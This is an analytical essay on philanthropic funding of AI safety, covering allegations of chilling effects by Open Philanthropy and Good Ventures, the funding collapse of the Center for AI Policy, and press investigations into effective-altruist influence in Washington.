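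The commenter claimed to have seen Open Philanthropy try to block or restrain several people who wanted to explain the dangers of AI plainly to policymakers. As the commenter understood it, Open Philanthropy thought these people were too inexperienced and might do harm. The commenter also blamed its leaders for steering talented people towards testing AI models and the companies' voluntary safety policies because they trusted the companies too much. The commenter suspected that the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction would probably not have happened if its organiser had been deeply involved in that circle.

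If accurate, this is influence as well as chilling, because a funder that discourages a campaign changes what people do. The statement is a poor test, however, because it succeeded, and nobody remembers the bad campaigns that a cautious funder prevented. The commenter admitted that some of this gatekeeping may have been useful. People who understood the technical arguments often had no policy experience, and experienced officials often knew little about advanced AI. The commenter also thought the blocking had become less severe.

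A member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team, writing in a personal capacity, answered a similar charge on the Effective Altruism Forum. They said that staff held a range of opinions, though none liked the status quo, and that people with and without grants often asked staff about their plans. Staff told them if they expected a plan to backfire. The reply makes this sound benign, but it confirms that staff gave such advice. Advice is hard to treat as just another opinion when it comes from an organisation that recommends where most of a field's money goes.

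### What Open Philanthropy admitted about the right

The most detailed defence came from Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy handled AI governance and policy. In *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024), he said that most guesses he had heard about why Open Philanthropy refused particular groups were wrong. He said it declined the vast majority of the opportunities it saw, often because another funder suited them better. He added that it advised more than 20 other philanthropists and, over the previous year, had helped move tens of millions of dollars from them to groups working on catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures had stopped funding.

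He called work with conservative audiences "especially urgent and neglected" because most people in AI policy were left of centre. His team regularly recommended right-of-centre projects to several funders. Jason, a forum user, noticed that his sentence about this did not mention Good Ventures. Jason did not object to a donor refusing work that conflicted with its values, but thought such a dominant funder should say so, since people choose careers partly based on what they expect to be funded.

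Five days later Muehlhauser confirmed the omission, saying that Good Ventures had indicated "some time ago" that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said the boundaries were fuzzy and might move, but were far from an aversion to anything slightly right of centre. Another user asked which kinds he meant and received no answer.

By the end of this exchange, Muehlhauser and Habryka agreed that Good Ventures excluded some conservative advocacy, but they disagreed about how much and whether it mattered. Muehlhauser said it should matter little, because his team had looked for such projects for years and had found few that were good enough. He said millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for them. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy did not know most of the people who could do this work well, partly because of its own and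 Good Ventures' earlier choices.

A shortage of good applicants fits both accounts. If few conservatives care about AI catastrophe, or if those who do have heard that the main donor does not want them and so do not apply, a funder that wants to support them will find little to fund. Muehlhauser's search is evidence against deliberate exclusion by his own team, but he could not have seen the people who never came forward.

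The value of a referral is also uncertain. Muehlhauser said that the other funders declined most of his team's recommendations, but that taken together the recommendations often led to a grant. For example, if five funders each accept one recommendation in five and decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. About a third of the groups would still get nothing, whereas Good Ventures almost always funded a grant that Open Philanthropy formally recommended. Funders who take advice from the same staff may also share the same doubts, which would lower the 67%.

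Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser denied this, especially for his own team, and Habryka admitted that he knew least about that team. In 2025 other donors supplied roughly a fifth of the money the organisation directed, so by a simple count Habryka's estimate was too high for that year. But he had wanted to count only gifts that would not have happened without Open Philanthropy's advice, and outsiders cannot calculate that total.

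Outsiders tried to settle the question with the published grants. One gave a language model Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants and asked it to find right-of-centre political groups in the United States. It found none, but it gave a weak answer to a follow-up question about left-of-centre groups, and the list did not cover money from other donors. Another pointed to older grants, including three to the Niskanen Center for work on immigration and one in 2021 to the American Conservative Union's criminal justice programme. These show that there was no long-standing refusal to fund any conservative group, but they are not evidence about AI policy after 2023.

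### The donor's own admission

The strongest evidence of a chilling effect came from Moskovitz, who told Habryka in the June 2024 thread that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He added that he had not intended it and would try to mitigate it if he could.

Because Moskovitz later deleted his account, the forum now shows his comments as anonymous, and Aceso Under Glass warns that other anonymous people wrote in the same thread. But a version of his profile page that still carries his name lists the comment as his, with the remark about paying for the platform, which confirms that he wrote it.

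An admission like this deserves more weight than an accusation because it goes against the interest of the person making it. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a chilling effect exists. If a critic who has lost a grant would allege one 80% of the time when it exists and 50% of the time when it doesn't, the allegation would raise the reader's estimate to only about 62%. If a donor would admit to one 20% of the time when it exists and 2% of the time when it doesn't, the admission would raise the estimate from 50% to about 91%.

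Moskovitz's comment deserves somewhat less weight than that, and it is weaker evidence about grantees than readers tend to assume. He was not an independent witness. He did not work in the office, so he trusted Habryka's impression of other people's feelings over his own. The people he meant were mainly Open Philanthropy's staff, and he had just pointed out that, as far as he knew, nobody had been fired over the dispute and many of them still agreed with Habryka.

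Caution among grantmakers may matter more than caution among grantees, though. If staff hesitate to propose a grant because they expect Good Ventures to dislike it, a group can lose money even if it was never cautious itself. Habryka predicted that staff would say they could no longer make a "non-trivial chunk" of their most valuable grants. Berger agreed with "non-trivial" but thought it was a matter of judgement whether the change was huge.

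### Reopening in October 2025

In March 2025, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger 2025) described "a major change in our direction". Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending its founders wanted, and Open Philanthropy would put more effort into working with other donors. This plan predated the exits, but they sped it up.

On 1 October 2025 an update to Berger's forum post reported that Good Ventures would again consider funding some of the areas it had left. It was open to supporting work on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, and some smaller areas such as research on humanity's long-term strategy, case by case. Open Philanthropy hoped to publish clearer limits later. It did not regard the change as huge, because it already had more donors to approach.

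The update did not explain the change of mind. The criticism may have had some effect. Politics may also have been a cause, since Republicans had controlled the White House and both houses of Congress since January, and a group that could not talk to them had little chance of passing a federal law. In November 2024, Muehlhauser already expected grantees to work more with Republicans for this reason. Whatever the cause, the words "a wider range" confirm that the earlier range had been narrower.

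The reopening weakens the idea that Moskovitz had a fixed ideological test for AI groups, but it does not undo the effects on people who had already changed plans. A conservative who decided in 2024 to work on something else would not necessarily come back. A case-by-case policy also leaves applicants unsure what is acceptable.

### What grantees did, said and believed

Changes in what groups did are the easiest to find. Habryka's best example predates the exits. He had worked on SFF and then on Lightspeed Grants, a programme meant to help donors besides Tallinn give to the field. About 14 months before the June 2024 thread, Open Philanthropy told him it would fund nothing at Lightcone except LessWrong, and he stopped much of his work on Lightspeed. He said Open Philanthropy staff had also discouraged his work on SFF and Lightspeed in conversation over the years.

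Only Habryka has publicly described most of this, and he conceded that it was not crazy to leave such projects to Tallinn. Moskovitz accepted that the field needed more donors and was sorry if Open Philanthropy had discouraged Habryka. If Habryka's account is right, Open Philanthropy, as Good Ventures' adviser, changed what his group did but not what it believed, and one of the projects that suffered might have made the group less dependent on Good Ventures. Good Ventures had not yet announced its limits, so Open Philanthropy's own judgement probably explains much of the decision.

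The groups that lost money show no sign of adopting Good Ventures' opinions. Rethink Priorities kept seeking funding for invertebrate research, and Habryka criticised Moskovitz more openly after the exits than many people who still had grants. By 2026 Moskovitz was among the first donors to Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking fund, even though Habryka had not recanted.

However, a group that has already lost its grant has little reason to keep quiet, so evidence of chilled speech would have to come from groups that were still funded. In January 2025 Muehlhauser posted what he called a convenience sample of about 30 examples of his colleagues and grantees publicly criticising leading AI companies. After Habryka questioned one of the names, Muehlhauser acknowledged that two of the examples came from journalists whose publication Open Philanthropy had never funded. The rest are good evidence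 that grantees could criticise the companies, but they don't show whether grantees could criticise Moskovitz or cooperate with the right, the subjects on which Habryka expected silence. Habryka thought that criticising Open Philanthropy carried little risk and that criticising Good Ventures carried more.

People can also fear a funder that has not threatened them. Someone who co-wrote a paper critical of the field recalled that senior scholars had feared Open Philanthropy would not fund them because of such papers. This person had asked for their evidence, found it unconvincing, and had the opposite experience with Open Philanthropy's staff. Another forum user explained that such fears persist because a grantmaker who takes offence can quietly decide not to fund a critic, who would never find out. Caution is therefore rational even if such grudges are rare, and a tolerant funder cannot easily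 prove that it is tolerant.

Changed beliefs are the hardest effect to establish, and nobody in these arguments named a person whose views on AI had changed because of Good Ventures. Muehlhauser described his own views in December 2024. Since 2010 he had personally thought that if anyone built superintelligence under anything like current conditions, everyone would probably die or lose power, though he was less sure after taking other people's judgements into account. He attributed his difference from Yudkowsky to how confident people can reasonably be about unknown technology, not to what is acceptable in polite company. He encouraged people who were more certain than he was to argue their case loudly.

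Muehlhauser also thought that most concrete progress had come from people working behind the scenes for years on things such as export controls and the companies' safety policies. Habryka suspected that this work had done more harm than good, partly because many of the people doing it could not state their real motives. A forum user, titotal, described pressure in the other direction, saying that sceptics in effective altruism diplomatically called the risk uncertain when they privately thought it was nonsense. A third user observed that both could be true, since believers may soften their views outside the movement and sceptics inside it, a behaviour economists call preference falsification.

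The timing does not help much either, because other things changed along with Good Ventures' policy. Holden Karnofsky had stopped leading Open Philanthropy, and two commenters thought this explained its greater caution. One of them had read roughly four years of its grants and found that almost all those that might help with superintelligence dated from before he left. If they are right, the change of leadership caused some of what people blame on Good Ventures. AI was also advancing quickly, and a new administration had taken office in Washington.

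### The FTX collapse as a comparison

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 for reasons unrelated to its grantees' opinions, so its collapse avoids the main weakness of the Good Ventures case. Ahmed found that the AI safety community kept growing afterwards. But nobody appears to have tracked each grantee of Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund and compared what they published before and after the bankruptcy, so some may have left the community despite its overall growth.

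Coefficient Giving (2024) reported that a "chaotic macro environment" had led it to revise its priorities and expand its work on global catastrophic risks, so a grantee that lost FTX's money in those years could apply to a growing funder with a very similar outlook. A group that had been hiding its doubts to please the Future Fund would have had the same reason to hide them from Open Philanthropy. FTX's collapse would therefore test donors' influence only on grantees that moved to a donor with different views or found no new donor.

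The bankruptcy also affected Moskovitz, the donor who remained. He had seen FTX as a sign that more large donors were coming, and after it failed he became fixated on the lack of them. He told the forum that having another big funder had not protected his reputation, because outsiders saw him as another believer in Bankman-Fried's worldview. FTX's failure probably contributed to the 2024 withdrawal.

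The clearest case of self-censorship from the FTX years concerns the donor's honesty, not AI. habryka wrote that he had been intimidated into not sharing his concerns about FTX more widely, and counted this among the worst mistakes of his career. He blamed community norms that discourage accusations, such as demands to check everything with the accused first, and did not say he feared losing a grant. His account is more credible because he was admitting his own failure. It suggests that even an unusually outspoken critic can keep quiet about a powerful donor for reasons that have little to do with money.

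A survey could test part of the case against Good Ventures. Habryka offered to bet that most of Open Philanthropy's staff would report a large change in which grants they could make, and proposed asking them. If the survey were confidential and also asked grantees which projects they had dropped and whether anyone had told them to, it would reach the people who had the most reason to stay silent in the forum thread. Neither Open Philanthropy nor its critics seem to have published such a survey.

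## A group that lost its funding: the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) asked the US Congress for a law that would let the government block dangerous AI systems. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and individual donors funded it. CAIP closed in 2025 after its donors stopped giving. Good Ventures had never funded CAIP.

Most of what outsiders know about the closure comes from two people with reasons to blame the donors. Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's executive director, was asking readers for money when he began writing about the group's troubles. Tristan Williams, a former research fellow there, wants somebody to fund a successor group. Outsiders know the donors' side mainly from a few short emails that Green-Lowe published.

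### What CAIP wanted and what it did

CAIP began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. In April 2024 it published a draft bill, the Responsible AI Act. It would have required developers of the most advanced general-purpose systems to hire private auditors. A small government office would have checked the audits and blocked a system's release if it wasn't satisfied. Williams describes this as a licensing regime. The bill would also have made wholesalers report large sales of AI chips, let groups that had lost at least $1 billion in an AI disaster sue for compensation, and given the government emergency powers over a system that was escaping human control.

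CAIP did not ask for a pause. Green-Lowe reported that congressional staff met talk of a ban with "blank stares" and quickly ended the meeting, while talk of audits led to invitations to come back. He argued that the bill would still help people who wanted a pause, because the government would already have the data and technical staff it needed to enforce one. In April 2025 CAIP rewrote the bill to rely more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy, hoping to appeal to Republicans in Congress rather than to please its donors.

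The Center for AI Policy's staff held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years. Green-Lowe said they met most of the people responsible for AI policy in Congress about once a quarter. At that rate, 406 meetings would cover only about 100 people even if they had all taken place in one year, so "most" must refer to a small group in key offices.

Three offices accepted CAIP's changes to their draft bills. According to Green-Lowe, the changes gave a safety office more power, kept safety officials financially independent and assigned new powers to agencies able to use them. None of the bills passed. Green-Lowe would not name the offices because that would break Washington's norms, so outsiders can't check CAIP's best evidence of success. Some of its public work is easier to verify. It endorsed about a dozen bills and was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening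 Act, which would have spent $5 million on ways for sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers. Williams said "we don't really know" whether CAIP had an impact.

### How the money ran out

In 2024 several donors made six-figure donations after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that recruiting an employee took about 80 hours, while raising that person's salary for the year took about one hour. CAIP hired as fast as it could find suitable people and reached ten staff in January 2025, when it needed about $1.6 million a year.

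CAIP's income then fell by more than half. By May 2025 it had about $150,000 left, enough to cover little more than a month. Eight donors had declined to fund it: Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), Manifund, MIRI, the blogger Scott Alexander and JueYan Zhang. Green-Lowe saw no way to shrink the group, since it had only two lobbyists for 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees.

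He appealed to the public that month, and Michael Dickens gave $10,000. Dickens's post *Where I am donating in 2024* had rated policy work as more promising than alignment research. A few gifts of that size could not replace the large donors' funding. In June, at the end of a seven-post series, Green-Lowe announced that CAIP could no longer pay anyone and had stopped operating.

### Why the donors said no

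Several people who knew the funding world told Williams that CAIP's own mistakes were the main cause. They thought it had hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable jobs, and lacked technical expertise. Its staff also disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. Williams had originally blamed the donors' general dislike of advocacy but became less sure after these conversations. This admission is stronger evidence than the rest of the account because it weakens Williams's case for more funding.

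The timing only partly fits this explanation, because many of the staffing problems date from 2023 and 2024, when money was still easy to raise. Green-Lowe says that by 2025 all three people who handled government relations had at least a decade of Washington experience. Donors may have been judging CAIP by what it was like in earlier years. Open Philanthropy told Green-Lowe that CAIP's lobbying record was "better than we initially thought" but still not strong enough, and doubted the group's "political aptitudes".

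Losing co-founder Thomas Larsen, who had many contacts in AI safety, may have hurt CAIP more than any single hire did. He left in the spring of 2024. According to Green-Lowe, Larsen had found political change harder than he expected, thought CAIP was too weak to succeed before superintelligence arrived, and wanted to do research and forecasting. When forum commenters suggested that donors had taken his departure as a signal, Green-Lowe agreed that this was among the most important parts of the story and said donors had relied on that signal far too heavily.

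No donor has confirmed this, and the published emails don't mention Larsen. The LTFF had also turned CAIP down in March 2024, before or around the time he left. Williams quotes an unnamed departing team member who gave three reasons for leaving: pessimism about Congress, a poor personal fit and a lack of excitement about the team. If donors did notice the departure, they could reasonably treat the last reason as information about CAIP. They would be wrong only if they counted the departure and the staffing problems as separate warnings when both reflected the same quarrel.

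The donors who refused CAIP did not judge it independently. Some told Green-Lowe they had heard from third parties that CAIP was not worth funding, and one SFF recommender wrote of "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". Eight independent refusals would be strong evidence against a group. If each donor had an even chance of refusing a good applicant, all eight would refuse one only once in 256 tries. But if most of these donors asked the same few people, their eight refusals may amount to little more than one opinion.

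A commenter on Green-Lowe's appeal argued that outsiders still had reason to be careful about funding a group that every major donor had refused. The commenter said donors often know things they can't publish because critics prefer to stay anonymous, so such a group may have hidden problems. Green-Lowe replied that he would probably have accepted the judgement if someone had told him whom CAIP had offended or why its proposals were unrealistic, but nobody did.

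### The case for caution about advocacy

Open Philanthropy also described in its email an "especially high bar" for groups that lobby, because of greater sensitivities and worse tax treatment. Its 2020 reasoning about regulation that might do harm would support such a bar, especially since Williams estimates that Congress passes fewer than one full repeal per two-year term on average. Advocates can also make AI safety a partisan cause, and an official who first hears about AI risk from a clumsy lobbyist may not listen to a better one later.

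Some donors also feared that weak groups would use up the time officials have for AI. Green-Lowe's own figures make this fear more plausible. He estimated that an average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, and a typical CAIP meeting lasted 30 minutes, so one bad meeting could use up a staffer's time for AI that year. Williams answered that meetings create interest, citing Representative Bill Foster, who visited a CAIP event where university teams demonstrated AI risks. Foster later attended other groups' events. But he is only one politician, and he may already have been interested.

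Williams's better argument is that AI was becoming a political issue whether or not safety groups took part. Refusing to fund lobbyists doesn't keep AI out of politics, so a donor has to compare a group's mistakes with what industry lobbyists would do unopposed. This makes advocacy easier to justify, but it doesn't help a donor decide which advocates to fund.

Open Philanthropy did fund one lobbying group, making large grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation, according to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*. Green-Lowe described that group as better known for moderate measures, such as funding for government standards work, while CAIP pushed for mandatory rules. Open Philanthropy may have preferred moderate demands, or it may have preferred the bigger and more experienced team. The second explanation would fit the email to CAIP, which praised the group's policy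 ideas but criticized its lobbying.

Some commenters suspected a third motive. They noted that Moskovitz and Karnofsky had financial or family ties to Anthropic, and that a successful CAIP might have slowed AI companies down. Another commenter replied that SFF had funded CAIP even though SFF's main donor, Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. So an investment in an AI company didn't stop every donor from supporting strict rules.

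The donors did not all want CAIP to be more moderate either. One LTFF manager wanted a blunter message. The manager worried that CAIP was confusing unreliable AI with AI that could kill everyone, and that it might give up honesty about extinction to gain political influence. Open Philanthropy doubted that CAIP had the skills for politics.

### Researchers, advocates and grantmakers

Green-Lowe thought the deeper problem was that donors preferred research. To show this, he counted the people who worked on AI governance in the United States, leaving out technical safety researchers, government employees and most professors. He used organisations' websites and people's LinkedIn pages to sort staff by job title, and divided the time of managers and support staff between research and advocacy. He found 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 to one.

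The ratio depends on which people are included. Green-Lowe excluded his own ten staff because he expected them to need other jobs, and this raised the ratio. He also excluded 22 people at the research group Epoch AI and 64 researchers at three British organisations, which lowered it.

| Who counts | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's count | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| With CAIP's ten staff, all as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
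| With Epoch AI and the British groups, all as researchers | 288.5 | 55.75 | 5.2 |
| With researchers' part-time advocacy, by his rough estimate | 180 | 65 | 2.8 |

Researchers outnumber advocates in every version of the count. Green-Lowe did not publish his list of names because some organisations prefer a low profile, so readers can't check how he classified people. He offered to show the list to those with a good reason to see it.

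The count also doesn't show that the ratio of researchers to advocates is wrong. Green-Lowe argued that it must be, comparing researchers to surveyors and advocates to carpenters. One surveyor helps a building crew of a thousand a lot, but in a crew of two, both people should be hammering. This comparison assumes that research affects policy only through advocates, but some researchers brief officials themselves, as Green-Lowe acknowledged. One commenter who accepted much of the argument also thought the field still lacked good enough answers about what to ask for.

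Green-Lowe's second count covered the people who choose the grants. He looked up the AI staff of five funders (Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, LTFF and SFF) and classified them by their previous jobs. He counted one person as a definite expert in political advocacy, five borderline cases as half an expert each, and ten people with a little political experience as 15% of an expert each, for a total of 1 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 5 experts. By a similar method, he counted 15 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 19 people with an academic style of work, who mostly read and wrote long, abstract documents, or 3.8 for every expert in political advocacy.

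The ratio depends heavily on the weights. If the five borderline cases counted as full experts instead of researchers, it would be 16.5 to 7.5, or 2.2 to one. If slight political experience counted for nothing, it would be 19 to 3.5, or 5.4 to one. He also allowed for jobs that Longview had not yet filled, and left out the outside advisers whom funders consult, who he thought were often junior and easy to ignore.

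Green-Lowe concluded that grantmakers funded researchers because they found research familiar. That may be true, but an organisation that had already decided to fund research would also hire people who understood it, so the two ratios could be similar even if neither caused the other. Open Philanthropy hired a political expert in April 2025, just after it turned CAIP down, and Longview was advertising for a policy specialist that June. If familiarity was the problem, advocates' chances should have improved as funders hired such people.

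### Grants without scorecards

Before CAIP, Green-Lowe spent five years managing competitions for public money to help homeless people. The judges used published scorecards. For example, a rehousing programme could earn up to three points for enrolling its clients in health insurance and up to eight for providing the apartments it had promised. He claimed that no major AI safety funder did anything like this, and that their decisions therefore rested on intuition. He sent the five funders a draft a week before publication. Some corrected details, but he said none of these corrections changed his main point.

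The claim is right about scorecards, but the funders did have criteria, and some used numbers. Open Philanthropy listed criteria including an applicant's record, judgement and cost-effectiveness, though it weighed them "holistically". SFF's recommenders estimate the value of each extra dollar. LTFF's managers scored each application from −5 to +5 and funded those that averaged above a threshold, which was 2.9 when the fund described the system. None of these funders told applicants in advance how many points a given achievement would earn.

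One grantmaker objected that groups would chase the points, for instance by arranging hundreds of useless meetings. Green-Lowe answered that a funder could also score the quality of meetings, and could overrule the total if it explained why. An LTFF manager doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria, which Green-Lowe refuted with examples from mainstream foundations.

A stronger objection is that a scorecard would not remove the disagreement about AI risk. A manager at LTFF once suggested comparing grants by "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. If CAIP's yearly budget of $1.6 million cut that chance by 0.01%, it would avert 100 micro-dooms at $16,000 each. If it cut the chance by 0.0001%, it would avert only one, at $1.6 million. Nobody has data that could show which figure is closer. The same manager later concluded that such estimates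 were too hard and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on their best guesses. Green-Lowe thought that even a rough order of magnitude would help, but two sincere people could give estimates that differ by a factor of 100.

Averaging scores can also put unusual groups at a disadvantage. Suppose five managers use LTFF's scale and threshold. A controversial group that gets 5, 5, 1, 1 and 1 averages 2.6 and receives nothing, while a group that everyone mildly likes gets 3 from each and is funded. SFF's method favours applications with one or two enthusiasts, so it would be more likely to fund the first group. Averaging might therefore have made it harder for a group like CAIP to find money.

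Clearer criteria would still have helped. Green-Lowe said that if he had known in 2023 what results donors expected, he might have told them the budget was too small, or changed CAIP's work to fit their expectations. He estimated that CAIP cost the movement about $2 million. Written reasons for refusals would also let outsiders see whether a donor had rejected a group for its competence or its opinions. Longview told him by email only that there were more promising opportunities in AI policy than its donors could fund.

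Funders say so little partly because they receive many applications and have few staff. A commenter on Green-Lowe's last post added that few qualified people want to be full-time grantmakers. One account of grantmaking at Open Philanthropy also mentioned a fear that journalists would use any reasoning the organization put online.

### Who took up the demand for strong laws

CAIP's closure is a clear example of a survival effect. The group kept its views, and no donor is known to have asked it to change them, but after losing its funding it no longer met congressional staff to argue for mandatory rules. In late summer 2025 Williams wrote that no advocacy organisation was still developing legislation that could greatly reduce the risk.

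Williams's own list of groups suggests that the gap was narrower than this. The AI Policy Network, led by a former Defense Department official, was lobbying Congress about superintelligence. PauseAI US had held more than 100 meetings with federal and state policymakers to ask for a treaty. Congress had lost a group that stood between the moderates and those who wanted a ban, and that had a drafted bill to hand out. Green-Lowe had designed CAIP for the period after a disaster, when politicians want a plan and such a group can matter a great deal.

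Lawmakers were still proposing strong AI laws a year after CAIP closed. The "kill switch" bill of July 2026 would give regulators emergency powers like those in CAIP's draft, and the Sanders-Casar proposal of September 2026 went well beyond anything CAIP had requested. The resemblance does not show that the drafters used CAIP's work, and rapid progress in AI had changed politics in the meantime.

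Money for advocacy recovered more slowly. A forum writer reviewed the 158 AI grants that Coefficient Giving had listed for 2025 and found three for policy work, none of which could pay for substantial lobbying. In its 2025 round, SFF recommended about $1.7 million for three groups that mainly lobby, roughly what CAIP would have needed for a year, so SFF had not turned against lobbying. One of its recommenders told CAIP that there were "more excellent US policy organizations than we had room to fund", and the grants to CAIP's competitors fit that explanation.

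Much more money arrived in 2026, notably for Public First Action. A reader commenting on Transformer said people in these communities were increasingly interested in funding politics and policy. Around the same time, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker, speaking personally, said the team was limited more by the work of finding and creating good grants than by money. About a year earlier, Open Philanthropy had told CAIP that there were not enough donors.

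Most of the new money went to election campaigns and to groups with moderate demands, but Moskovitz's gift to MIRI shows that by 2026 a strict position did not rule out his support. If CAIP had survived another year, it might have found the money it needed, though money would not have resolved the doubts about its team.

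## Investigations by journalists and opponents, and the groups' replies

The Center for AI Policy's staff thought donors spent too little on advocacy, while outside critics usually complain that rich donors have used advocacy groups to manufacture public concern about AI. In 2023 most of these critics were researchers and watchdogs who thought talk of extinction distracted Congress from bias, privacy and monopoly. By 2026 the loudest were investors and conservatives who wanted few limits on AI companies. In September 2026 the Pentagon joined them with the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, saw the slogan as part of an effort to discredit fears about AI before Congress acted on them.

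Nearly all the investigators trace donations, past jobs, marriages, friendships and former housemates, and present the results as a network. The individual ties are usually easy to confirm but harder to interpret, because a network map does not show what people believed before they were funded. Readers therefore cannot tell from the map whether a donor chose people who already agreed or persuaded people who did not.

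### Politico and the Washington fellows

The first major investigation, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023), reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created the year before. US law lets nonprofits pay people who work in government in this way. The three senators who led the majority's work on AI law each had a Horizon fellow for AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, was planning a licensing system for AI companies and had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

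Other records mostly support Politico's factual claims. Politico put the money set aside for the first fellows at nearly $3 million, and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later gave $2.9 million. Politico's account of the $30 million grant to OpenAI, and of Holden Karnofsky sharing a home with Dario Amodei, matches Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant page. Open Philanthropy's website listed "drafting legislation" among the fellows' likely tasks.

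Much of this was on public web pages, so Lazzaro (2023) went too far by writing in a Fortune newsletter a few days later that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, made the complaint more carefully. He thought paying fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask who was behind them, and he wanted full disclosure of where they came from.

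Politico had much less evidence that the fellows changed any law. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and a Senate committee said its fellow had worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act. These offices had reasons to play down the fellows' role, but Politico did not identify any clause that a fellow had written.

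The best evidence of an attempt to shape legislation concerns the think tank RAND. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study AI risk. The same month a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of another policy network. He wrote that about 40 congressional staffers from both parties had already seen it, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the draft was not final. If that many staffers had already seen the proposal, Alstott had probably started it before the grant, which suggests that Open Philanthropy funded work already under way rather than prompting it. But Open Philanthropy's grant investigations took months, so the two organisations may have been discussing money while Alstott was writing.

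Some of the replies to Politico were weak or incomplete. Horizon and Open Philanthropy both said they did not screen fellows for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Politico then found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though the document also welcomed ideological diversity. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, would not say how much it had spent on fellows since the first grant. The two groups could have used these figures to answer the charge of hidden dependence.

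Levine also said that the OpenAI grant had supported safety work and was not an investment. This is accurate but omits the seat on OpenAI's board, which was the expected source of most of the grant's benefit, according to the grant page. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gave a better answer. It acknowledged that Open Philanthropy was its largest donor but said that it chose its own projects. It also pointed out that some of its researchers emphasised harms AI was already causing, which readers can check against its publications.

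A second report, Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, quoted more than half a dozen sceptical researchers who thought the fellows were skewing how policymakers discussed AI safety. These researchers were competing for the same lawmakers' attention, so their opinions are weak evidence of how large the effect was. But supporters and critics of the fellowships agreed that the effect could be large because Congress had very few technical experts and Open Philanthropy had offered to pay for some.

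### Counting the "existential risk" ecosystem

In December 2023 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of how the media cover technology, estimated in Techdirt's *2023* that effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into an AI existential risk "ecosystem" since 2014. She used the funders' own published grants and two public donation databases. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, with smaller amounts from SFF, FTX's Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. Her estimate excludes work on nearer problems such as privacy, fairness and disinformation. Weiss-Blatt has also published a guide to the organisations involved.

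Her total is plausible. Campos and Schiff put Open Philanthropy's share at about $330 million by 2023, which would leave about $170 million from all other donors. Press.lv, a Latvian news site, later reported her count as more than 300 organisations and about $780 million from Open Philanthropy alone. Press.lv is careless and garbles the donors' names, but the $780 million is about right. The $330 million plus what Coefficient Giving says it committed in 2024 and 2025 comes to about $850 million.

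One of her main figures is too high. Like InfluenceWatch, she valued Vitalik Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute at about $665 million, which is more than the institute's total income that year.

Other critics have inflated such totals much more. The *Washington Examiner*'s *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) said that effective altruism had put billions of dollars into the AI debate, and cited a figure of $5.9 billion over six years from the Bull Moose Project, an "America First" group. That figure covers political causes, lobbying and grantmaking in general. It is about seven times what the largest AI safety funder had given the field by the end of 2025.

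Even if Weiss-Blatt's total of half a billion dollars is accurate, it does not show that money created the concern, because donors spent most of it on research and training. The former Center for AI Policy employee put advocacy's share at between 1% and 15%. If that range held over the decade Weiss-Blatt counted, between $5 million and $75 million went to advocacy.

In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune (2025) that the field was far less unified than Sacks described. Weiss-Blatt's map supports Adelstein, since it includes university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs. But the map is still a useful warning to politicians, because a senator who gets the same advice from ten organisations with the same main funder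 may mistake two or three opinions for ten.

### Was Humans First a front?

In early 2026 Humans First, a new group separate from Humans in Control, began holding town halls where conservatives and progressives complained together about AI companies. In March, in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel accused Humans First of being an effective altruist front. He reported that Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, who both worked at the Center for AI Safety, had incorporated it, and that the Center had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. In his view, the group's purpose was to sell conservatives a plan to censor AI. Sacks shared the article in a post that drew more than 21 million views, and Elon Musk called it "troubling". Leicht had predicted in September 2025 that the industry would make this kind of accusation against any movement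 that safety funders paid to build.

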